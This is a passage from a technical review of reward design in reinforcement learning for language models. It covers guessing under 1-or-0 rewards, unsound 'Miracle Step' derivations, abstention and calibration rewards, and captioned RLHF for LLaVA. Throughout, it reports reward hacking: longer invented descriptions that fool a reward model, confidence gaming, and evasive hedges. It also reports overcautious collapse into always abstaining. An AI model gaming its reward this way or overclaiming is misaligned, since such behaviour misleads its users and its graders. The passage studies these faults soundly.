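| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Three of the models declined to answer far more often than they had before any training. The smallest model's rate of declining barely changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the mixture, but it reached about 90% when they made up 30%.

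The mixture reduced accuracy on solvable problems. Most changes were between 0 and 5 percentage points, but on one set of 40 competition problems the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points. When half of the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, because refusals also rose on factual questions, which weren't in the training data. That may be too generous, since all the solvable test questions were mathematical. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions would have answered an ordinary one, such as "What is the capital of France?"

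The rewards also limit what this mixture can teach. Suppose the policy assigns a problem probability u of being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Declining earns an average reward of u and answering earns (1 − u)p, so declining is better only when u is above p/(1 + p), which is 23% for p = 0.3. A policy that couldn't tell broken problems from sound ones would set u to 10% for all of them and always answer. The three larger models must therefore have learned to spot the broken ones. But when a problem is clearly sound and just too hard, u is close to zero, so guessing still earns more on average than declining. The mixture therefore teaches a policy to notice faulty questions but not to admit that a sound question is too difficult. The next section covers rewards that encourage that admission.

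Other studies have also found that models attempt more questions after training for reasoning, but not all of them suggest that the reward is the cause. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, its successor trained with reinforcement learning, left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its confidence was better calibrated. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 102 after training only to imitate reasoning examples, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. Its accuracy on shared questions fell slightly, and its calibration got worse. Imitation can therefore also make a model attempt more questions, although the examples came from R1 and may have passed on R1's readiness to answer.

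Ravikumar describes two more findings. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models more likely to call software tools that didn't exist or didn't fit the task, even though the problems involved no tools. Prompting a model to reason, without any training, also made these errors more likely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining from answering, averaged over two pairs of models.

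Training for reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess more. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that they may have used their extra thinking to recognise what they didn't know. The best evidence that a plain 1-or-0 reward makes models guess more is the experiment by Shi and colleagues, because they compared the same models before and after training and could reverse the effect by changing what was rewarded.

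### Correct answers that come out of nowhere

A grader that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on about 9,000 maths problems with the usual 1-or-0 reward. Four annotators with mathematical training read four of the model's responses to each of 170 problems, looking for correct answers reached by unsound reasoning.

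The researchers found six kinds of fault. Often the model divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, or tested a rule on a few cases and declared it general. Sometimes an invalid method happened to give the right answer, as when someone "simplifies" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. In another kind, which they call a Miracle Step, the model suddenly jumped to the correct result. In one response, it failed twice to find a pair of functions that satisfied an equation, then wrote down the correct pair and carried on as if it had derived them.

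The researchers suspected that the model was recalling answers from its earlier training. To test this, they had it give a final answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely candidates. These included the correct answer in 83% of the Miracle Step cases, compared with 63% of the other cases where the model had reached a correct answer with unsound working. This fits the memory explanation, but 64 is a generous number of candidates, and the researchers call the link a correlation.

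A Miracle Step is a form of overclaiming because the response presents a correct answer as the result of a derivation that doesn't exist. This misleads readers who rely on the working, and once a model has learned to write this way, its responses contain no warning when it jumps to a wrong number.

To address this, the researchers graded the working. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, requiring, for example, that each step follow from earlier ones and that the solution check its conditions. The rubrics were meant to accept any valid method, not just the one in a reference solution. The researchers then trained a small model to score responses from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and used that score, scaled to between 0 and 1, in place of the 1-or-0 reward. They left the rest of the training unchanged.

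Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 in the evaluation, and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless slips rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model now wrote out more steps and so had more chances to make one. Each model also tried every problem from the AIME 2024 competition 1,024 times. The share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The rubric-trained model got another 21.3% of the problems right, but only with faulty working.

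Gemini judged which solutions were sound, and it had also written the rubrics and supplied the scores for training the small grader. Human annotations suggest that this didn't bias it towards the rubric-trained model. It wrongly rejected about 17% of that model's sound solutions and about 16% of the ordinary model's.

### The payoff and the answer key

These problems come largely from what the grader rewards, rather than from its extra knowledge. A grader with the same reference answer could deduct a point for errors, and at p = 0.3 the policy would learn to abstain. The grader needs the reference answer to do this, since it can't penalise wrong answers it can't identify. Both successful remedies also gave the grader more information: which problems were unanswerable in one case, and what a sound solution requires in the other.

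The need for an answer key affects what a model learns, because a developer who needs a reference answer for every question will collect questions that have one. "I don't know" is then never the correct response, and it counts as a failure under any payoff that compares answers with the key, unless the developer makes an exception. Shi and colleagues had to create their unanswerable problems, using edits by o3-mini, because the original collection had none. When two of them checked a sample of the edits, about 13% weren't properly unanswerable, so the grader sometimes had the wrong reference answer.

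An answer key makes it easy to ignore the reasoning, because checking a number against the key takes little effort and almost always gives the right verdict on that number. A grader without the key would have to judge the working and might notice a missing step. But it might also be fooled by a fluently written mistake, so removing the key would not solve the problem. The rubric experiment suggests that developers should check more than the final answer.

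### Guessing as a way to learn

Rewarding guesses can also help, because a policy that declines to try never has the occasional successes it needs to learn from. Suppose a policy solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts, and each update uses eight responses. About 7.7% of updates will include a correct response if the policy always tries, but only 0.8% will if it declines nine times out of ten. A penalty of 1 for errors would make this worse, because an attempt would earn −0.98 on average and the policy would learn to decline before it had learned to solve anything.

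How much this matters depends on whether RLVR teaches models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Tu and colleagues review studies in which the original model nearly or fully matched the trained one when given the same number of attempts. In those cases, training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Other studies found that long training produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model didn't, with the largest gains where the original model was weakest. If those findings hold up, early attempts with little chance of success are very valuable.

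However, attempting a hard problem is different from guessing. Rewarding a model when it works through a problem and reaches an uncertain answer that proves correct reinforces a method that may work again, while rewarding a lucky jump to the answer reinforces whatever text came before the jump. In the rubric experiment, marking down such jumps didn't stop the model from exploring, since it found sound solutions to more than twice as many AIME problems. The rubric also gave partial credit for good reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, so the model could learn from failures that a 1-or-0 grader would have given 0.

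The argument for exploration also applies only to answers the model can work out. If the model never learned someone's birthday, repeated training on the question can at most make it memorise that one date. Allowing guesses only in mathematics, where they help, can still make a model guess more on factual questions. Shi and colleagues trained their models only on solvable maths problems, and the models became less willing to decline factual questions that nobody can answer.

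## Questions that also reward abstaining or stating confidence

When a grader has the reference answer, the developer can stop encouraging guesses by changing only the rewards. The simplest change is to give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer.

Answering beats abstaining only when p, the policy's chance of being correct, is above L/(1 + L), which is also the threshold for the benchmark penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, so a policy with p = 0.3 should abstain, because answering would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average.

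The earlier group of 20 responses had 10 abstentions and 10 guesses, 3 of which were correct. With L = 3, the average reward is −0.9, so each abstention has an advantage of +0.9, each correct guess +1.9 and each wrong guess −2.1. The guesses now have an average advantage of −0.9, so training makes the policy less likely to guess.

If all 20 responses had been guesses, the size of the penalty would hardly have mattered. A larger L widens the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong guesses, which makes the whole update bigger but doesn't make abstaining more likely. Standard GRPO cancels even this increase, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to do so through the penalty alone.

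### Training with different penalties

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set L to 1 in *TruthRL*, which puts the threshold at 50%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Before training, the model got 48.8% of the test questions right and 43.5% wrong. Afterwards it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, and declined the other 24%. A model trained with a grader that treated abstentions as errors got 60.3% right but 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. On a subset of questions that hardly any method could answer, this model was wrong nearly every time, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5% of them.

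Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the confidence threshold for answering to 25% and 75%. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions and got 26.9%, 19.4% and 15.8% wrong. They conclude that 0 works best. However, they ranked the three models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the scoring rule used to train the model with the 0 reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the +0.5 model would score highest, with 51.6 points per hundred questions compared with 49.2 for the 0 model.

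The three-way reward carried over to new tasks better than imitation did. To test imitation, the researchers fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to every CRAG question it had failed in all 256 attempts. On school maths problems, that model declined to answer 91.3%, although the original model had solved 83% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward declined to answer 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

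In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested different penalties for errors in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen3 model with each of six penalties, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of L = 1, it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, and the remaining 3% or so were errors and malformed responses. With L = 10, it was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered.

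On harder maths problems, a four-billion-parameter model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong. A penalty of 1 cut this to 6.25% and lowered the share of correct answers by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut it to 2.75%, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems.

Stating the penalty in the prompt worked much less well than training. Mohamadi and colleagues gave eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions with stated penalties of up to 100 for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, stating the penalty did raise scores, perhaps because the models or the questions were different. Training one model on many penalties, each stated in the prompt, helped only a little: its abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points across the range of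 penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

Separate models can also be used in sequence, with the next model asked when one abstains. On the maths problems, the researchers asked the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one each time they got "I don't know". This reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.1% for a majority vote over 16 responses from the least cautious model.

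### Giving up before learning to answer

With a penalty of 20, the model in the logic-puzzle experiment ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but only 10% of them by step 300. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of collapse into abstaining the "abstention trap".

A penalty for errors can lead a policy to abstain on questions it could still have learned to answer. Once it always abstains, every response in every group receives a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and training has no further effect.

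Gao and colleagues found that most groups of responses containing both abstentions and answers had no correct answer. In such a group, abstaining always has a positive advantage, however small the penalty for errors. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, with payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size, and at the smallest batch size the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

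Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other responses in the group. An abstention gets −1, the same as an error, if at least one response is correct, and +1 if none is. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this rule and the other half use ordinary right-or-wrong marking, which does not encourage abstaining when no response in the group is correct. In the second stage, all the questions use the new rule.

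When the researchers replaced the first stage's mixture with right-or-wrong marking alone, the model stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage couldn't reverse this, because the model wrote no abstentions for the grader to reward.

The new rule also teaches the model to abstain only on questions it almost never gets right, rather than on all the questions it would probably get wrong. A policy with a 30% chance of being right will produce at least one correct answer in 94% of groups of eight, so the grader will usually penalize it for abstaining.

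This may explain the mixed results. On NaturalQuestions, the Llama model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% after ordinary three-way training. If a correct answer counts as +1 and an error as −1, its total rises slightly, from 23.4 to 26.0 points per hundred questions. For a Qwen2.5 model, the total falls from 6.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues report an improvement for both models because their reliability score penalizes frequent abstention more.

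*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses another way to keep the model from always abstaining, which its reward alone would encourage. The grader compares each response with web pages collected in advance for that prompt. It gives 0 if the pages contradict anything in the response and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always earns 1, the highest possible score.

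A penalty for drifting from its original behaviour keeps the model answering. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 75% of the time and with "I don't know" 5% of the time. Correct answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the way to increase reward with the smallest penalty is to drop the wrong answers and keep the other two in their original ratio of four to one. A real model can't do this perfectly, because it often can't distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones.

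After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. The share of questions it answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while the share it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18%. When Chen and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, it was right as often as before training, so it had kept its factual knowledge.

### Scoring a stated probability

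A three-way reward sets one confidence threshold for everyone, but how much harm an error does depends on who is asking. If the model states its confidence, each reader can choose their own threshold. To train a model to do this, the grader needs a proper scoring rule, most commonly the Brier score. If the policy states confidence q, the Brier score is (1 − q)² when the answer is correct and q² when it is wrong, and lower is better.

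Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward of 1 or 0. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². With probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, only the term (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence q, and it is zero when q = p. The policy should therefore state q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the policy should also give the answer that is most likely to be correct. At p = 0.3, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.27.

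In the coin game, "left, 70% sure" earns 0.49 and "right, 30% sure" earns 0.09. The reward also makes information more valuable. A policy that looks under the lid can name the correct box with full confidence and earn 1, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is below 0.51. Under right-or-wrong marking, the penalty had to be below 0.3.

RLCR's reward is related to the three-way one. Dividing the three-way payoffs by 1 + L gives 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the threshold L/(1 + L). If the grader picks t at random between 0 and 1, and treats the response as an abstention when its stated confidence q is below t, then a correct answer earns q − q²/2 on average and a wrong one −q²/2, which is half of RLCR's reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove more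 generally that any reward that never favours dishonest confidence or a worse answer is a weighted average of three-way payoffs, apart from a possible fixed bonus for being correct.

### Why a wrong answer can score well

If the reward were only the Brier score, the policy could get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0%. An honest policy has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at p = 0.3 but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The extra point for a correct answer removes the incentive to write nonsense.

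The extra point doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. The log score gives ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is proper, but it has no lower limit, so a confident error can cost any amount. With one point added for correctness, an honest answer at p = 0.3 earns

0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.31

Nonsense with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0, so the policy does better by being wrong on purpose whenever p, the chance that its real answer is correct, is below about 65%. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but can't bring it to zero. For small p, the average penalty for stating confidence honestly is roughly p × (1 + ln(1/p)), while the average bonus is a fixed multiple of p, so the penalty exceeds the bonus once p is small enough. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is p(1 − p), which never exceeds p, so a one-point bonus is enough to remove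 the incentive to answer wrongly.

Tan and colleagues found this effect, mainly on hard questions, when they trained the same model with different rewards on reading questions with some of the source paragraphs removed. With ordinary right-or-wrong marking, the model got 62.7% of the easiest questions right and 21.0% of the hardest. RLCR's reward gave similar figures of 63.2% and 20.3%. When they doubled the weight of the Brier score, accuracy fell to 53.0% on the easiest questions and 9.6% on the hardest. With the log score and a bonus of one point, it fell to 20.2% and 2.0%. Accuracy returned to normal when they cut the log score to about a fifth of its weight. This limits the problem to answers with a chance of about 1% or less of being right.

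They call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, but some of it amounts to abstaining. In some runs the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of 0. With the double-weighted Brier score, an answer with honest confidence p earns p(2p − 1), which is below 0 whenever p is below 50%. A three-way reward with L = 1 would also teach a policy to give up in those cases. This is a fault only if the reader would rather have a weak answer with low confidence than no answer.

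### Missing paragraphs and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. They kept both relevant paragraphs in a third of the questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. The grader always had the reference answer, but for many questions the policy's input did not contain it, although the policy might have learned it in earlier training.

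Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, with answers sorted into ten bins by confidence. On HotpotQA test questions, it was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 0.37 if it claimed to be certain every time. Consistent with this, the stated confidence of the model with ordinary training was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones.

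A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time would have a perfect score if it stated 62% confidence for every answer. A second measure is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one. For RLCR this was 69%, compared with 50% for a model whose confidence carries no information. So the model's confidence matched its overall success rate very well but predicted which answers were correct only moderately well.

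Most of the improvement came from the reward. RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to write the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09.

On six other datasets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense, the gains were smaller. The original model's calibration error was 0.40, which ordinary training raised to 0.46 and RLCR cut to 0.21. Accuracy was 53.9% after ordinary training and 56.2% after RLCR. An error of 0.21 is still large, and when asked the same question several times, the model sometimes gave different answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

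### How the alternatives compare

In theory, RLCR's reward doesn't trade accuracy for calibration, but training with it can in practice. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on maths problems, separately with an ordinary reward and with RLCR. RLCR lowered accuracy on maths benchmarks by 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. All three were much better calibrated after RLCR than after ordinary training, including on unfamiliar tasks.

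Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. The model loses reward for having trusted its reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for any gap between its confidence in the reasoning and in the answer when the answer is right. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and on unfamiliar tasks it cut Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error from 0.20 to 0.16. However, the added terms make the reward favour understating confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a policy that is right half the time earns the most reward by stating 40%. The method may therefore work partly by offsetting the overconfidence that RLCR leaves.

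If the developer knows in advance how heavily to penalize errors, training with that penalty seems to work better than training the model to state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with an RLCR-style model that abstained whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the three-way reward did better at every penalty above zero, especially large ones. However, a single model that states its confidence can serve readers with different needs.

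Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, asked whether the policy itself needs to learn to abstain. They compared reinforcement learning with two ways of screening answers from an unchanged Qwen3-14B. The simpler one asks the model whether its answer is true and corrects the resulting probability using 500 questions with known answers. The other trains a separate copy of the model, the selector, to predict whether an answer is correct. Both methods show the answer only if the probability is above a threshold.

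Each method received 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and its scores were averaged over thresholds (t) of 65% and 85%. On trivia questions, the selector scored 0.042 and the simple filter 0.024. The best of four versions of reinforcement learning scored 0.009, and the other three scored below 0, which is worse than abstaining every time. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The filter showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. On a second set of questions, which none of the methods had trained on, every method scored below 0.

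This is a reason to try a filter first, but weak evidence against reinforcement learning, because each of those runs used only 504 questions and results varied widely between repeats. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, training the model with a penalty for errors worked far better than training it with right-or-wrong marking.

The answer key was also unreliable. The grader accepted only answers that matched a stored list, and in a review of 150 responses, chosen to include many doubtful cases, Terven and colleagues found 40 correct answers it had marked wrong. Under a three-way reward, such mistakes add noise and also lower the policy's apparent chance of being correct, so the policy learns to abstain on questions it can answer.

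### Forecasts with known outcomes

With a forecasting question, the evaluator has an answer that nobody had when the question was asked. The developer picks an event that has already happened, gives the policy only information from before it, and scores the policy's stated probability against the outcome. The outcome is missing from the policy's information as long as its earlier training text also stops before the event.

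In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on about 110,000 questions. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and better calibrated.

This required changing GRPO, because its division by the standard deviation interferes with proper scoring. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the policy makes two forecasts, 65% and 75%. Without that division, the higher forecast has an advantage of +0.03 under the Brier score if the event happens and −0.07 if it doesn't. On average this is 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.07 = 0, so the policy stays around the correct 70%.

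In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The higher forecast then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The same happens at 80% and 90%, so training pushes the policy towards certainty. Bereket and Leskovec reported this effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) and found that removing the division fixed it. The effect could also occur on ordinary questions, whenever all the responses in a group give the same answer and differ only in confidence. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their experiments.

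### Honest and evasive hedging

"Left, 70% sure" is an honest hedge because it gives the reader a probability that the grader can check over many rounds. If the grader gives full marks to any response that contains the reference answer, an evasive hedge such as "The coin is in the left or the right box" always earns 1, while naming the likelier box earns 0.7 on average.

A proper scoring rule doesn't solve this problem. "Left or right, 100% sure" is true and perfectly calibrated, so it would earn RLCR's maximum reward from such a grader. The grader itself has to reject answers like this. Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer on HotpotQA, so a list of candidates would count as wrong. The review by Terven and colleagues found that such a strict rule also rejects some correct answers.

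"I don't know" can also be evasive, if it lets the model avoid working out what is wrong with a question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a reference answer to discourage this. One of its problems gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. For unanswerable problems like this, the grader's reference is a short account of what is missing. A bare "I don't know" earns 0.3, and one that correctly identifies the missing information earns 1. A vague remark about insufficient information earns no extra credit, because it doesn't match the reference.

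On answerable problems, though, their grader gives −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A policy that would solve a problem 30% of the time if it were answerable should decline only if the probability that the problem is unanswerable is at least 57%, or at least 81% if the policy can't explain why. The mixture that Shi and colleagues used did not reward a model for saying that an answerable question was too hard, and this reward penalizes it for saying so. Liang and colleagues report that their three-billion-parameter model rivalled DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable questions.

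The best evidence of evasive hedging comes from longer responses, where a model has more ways to be correct without being useful. Chen and colleagues trained one model with a reward equal to the share of its claims that web pages supported. It made fewer false claims, partly by writing general statements that were trivially true or correct facts that had little to do with the request. Its score on a helpfulness test fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Another version of the reward, which penalized only contradicted claims, also led to less relevant responses.

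The all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit by adding safe claims, because one false claim still reduces it to 0, but it is easy to exploit by saying less. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the trained model wrote short, uninformative responses. With a suitable penalty, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The penalty kept those correct claims in, since the reward gave the model no credit for them.

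## Image descriptions scored with the help of human captions

A photograph has many good descriptions, so a grader can't mark a long description by matching it with an answer key. It has to judge which details are true, either from the image or from a record of what people saw in it, such as captions they wrote.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, gave human captions to the grader that scores LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. They believe they were the first to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) successfully to a model of this kind. LLaVA, the policy, gets the photograph but not the captions. It can therefore derive most of what the captions mention from the photograph, although it may fail to do so.

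### From 10,000 comparisons to a reward

The first of the three training stages was imitation. GPT-4 had written LLaVA's original training conversations from captions and object positions, without access to the images, and some of its text didn't match the pictures. Sun and colleagues kept 98,000 of these conversations and added about 122,000 examples based on human annotations. They blame LLaVA's invented details partly on GPT-4's errors and partly on the problem Schulman described, since the people who label the examples don't know what the model can make out in an image.

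In the second stage, raters compared 10,000 pairs of responses to questions about images, at a cost of $3,000. They chose the response with fewer invented details, or the more helpful one if there was no difference. A second network, the reward model, then learned to give each response a score r such that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. In the third stage, the policy answered about 72,000 questions and the reward model scored its answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

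In early runs, the reward model sometimes missed invented details, so the policy could earn high scores by including them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without producing responses that people would judge better. The reward model started as a copy of a fine-tuned LLaVA model, and Sun and colleagues attribute its weakness to that model's poor image recognition. If the policy and the reward model both mistake a parked motorcycle for a moving one, the reward model won't penalize a description of a rider who isn't there.

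They therefore gave the reward model extra text. Each photograph from COCO, a large collection of captioned images, came with five human captions, and each question from another dataset came with three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model had this text both when it learned from the raters' choices and when it scored the policy. The raters had worked from the image alone, so the reward model could learn from their choices how much to rely on the captions.

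Sun and colleagues made two other changes to the reward at the same time. Correct answers to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions earned 2 extra points, and most long responses lost points, because longer responses tended to contain more made-up details. A 100-token response lost about 1.1 points on an ordinary question and 4.5 points when the task was to describe the image in detail.

### Better ratings, but no fewer inventions

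The trained models did much better on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses relative to its own. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 86.3% to 94.1% of GPT-4's level, and the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 85.2% to 95.6%.

To measure invented details, Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions for which the original LLaVA had made up details in its answers. GPT-4 rated each response from 0 to 6. It couldn't take images as input, so it received a list of the objects in the picture and a human answer. The smaller model's average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05 and the larger one's from 2.43 to 2.53. But the share of responses with invented details was effectively unchanged. It went from 67% to 68% in the smaller model and from 55% to 57% in the larger one, a difference of one or two responses.

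Both results can be true because of how the rating scale works. Responses that contain something invented score 0 to 2 and those that don't score 3 to 6, with more informative responses scoring higher within each range. The averages must have risen because the responses became more informative.

The next table compares the smaller model after three kinds of training. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, and MMBench is a general multiple-choice test.

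| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plus RLHF without captions | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| Plus RLHF with captions and the extra rewards | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

Nearly all of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came without captions, but the gain on MMHal-Bench appeared only with the full method. Sun and colleagues explain that, without captions, the policy exploited the reward model by writing longer responses. That is plausible, but the full method also deducted points for length, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the captions contributed.

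The POPE results suggest the model became more cautious. If half of the objects asked about are present, the published accuracies imply that the fully trained model wrongly confirmed about 9% of absent objects, down from 14% after imitation. But it also missed about 25% of the objects that were present, up from 20%.

In later comparisons, the method did much worse than its successors. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that checks descriptions for objects that aren't in the image. LLaVA-1.5 named at least one such object in 46.3% of its descriptions, the model by Sun and colleagues in 38.1%, and a model trained with a method from 2025 in 10.5%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) also found that the model by Sun and colleagues scored highest on LLaVA-Bench but did much worse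 than the others on invented details.

### A missing rider and an airport in Houston

In one of the two example responses that Sun and colleagues print, the question is the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, and the reference answer is that nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA said the rider was a woman, and the model trained only by imitation said it was a man. The RLHF model said the image didn't provide enough information. It noted that the motorcycle was parked, then added that the rider could be a man, a woman or non-binary and that one shouldn't make assumptions.

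This response avoids the false statement, and Sun and colleagues present it as an example of reduced hallucination. It is still a poor hedge, because it treats the rider's gender as unknown instead of saying that there is no rider. The model had even mentioned that the motorcycle was parked, but didn't draw the conclusion. The response doesn't identify what is wrong with the question, so the grader used in *Abstain-R1* would have given it little credit.

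The other question asks where a photograph was taken. According to the reference, a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" slogan shows that it is an airport in Houston. The original LLaVA answered "an airport", and the imitation-trained model answered "the Houston airport". The RLHF model said the photograph was taken in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport, and that a large sign gave the airport's name.

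Sun and colleagues present this response as more helpful, and it may be correct. But Houston has more than one airport, and the slogan names only the city. If the sign has no other text, the model made a reasonable guess and then invented the evidence for it, which is overclaiming even if the guess is right. Captions would probably not have prevented this. A caption such as "people with suitcases in an airport" contradicts a claim that the scene is a train station, but it is compatible with any airport.

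The same question appears as a worked example in the instructions that GPT-4 received for rating MMHal-Bench. In the example, a response says that the airport's location can't be determined from the image. This is wrong, since the slogan names the city, but the instructions count the response as free of hallucination because it makes no false claim about what the picture shows. It would get at least a 3, while the detailed response would get at most a 2 if the airport's name counted as invented. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can do well on their benchmark, and recommend using it together with LLaVA-Bench.

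Two examples can't show how often a model behaves like this, especially when its developers chose them as illustrations. They also can't show the effect of the captions, because the paper doesn't include answers from a model trained without captions. The benchmark's categories, with 12 questions each, give a little more evidence, and neither example reflects a consistent trend there. On questions about things that aren't in the picture, the smaller model's rating fell from 2.08 to 1.83 and the larger one's rose from 1.75 to 2.67. On questions about the setting, the smaller model's rating rose from 2.17 to 2.25 and the larger one's fell from 3.83 to 3.25.

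A better test of the motorcycle response would use photographs that clearly show the rider. A model that hedges only when it is unsure would answer questions about those photographs, while one that has learned a stock disclaimer would still decline.

### True details that the captions leave out

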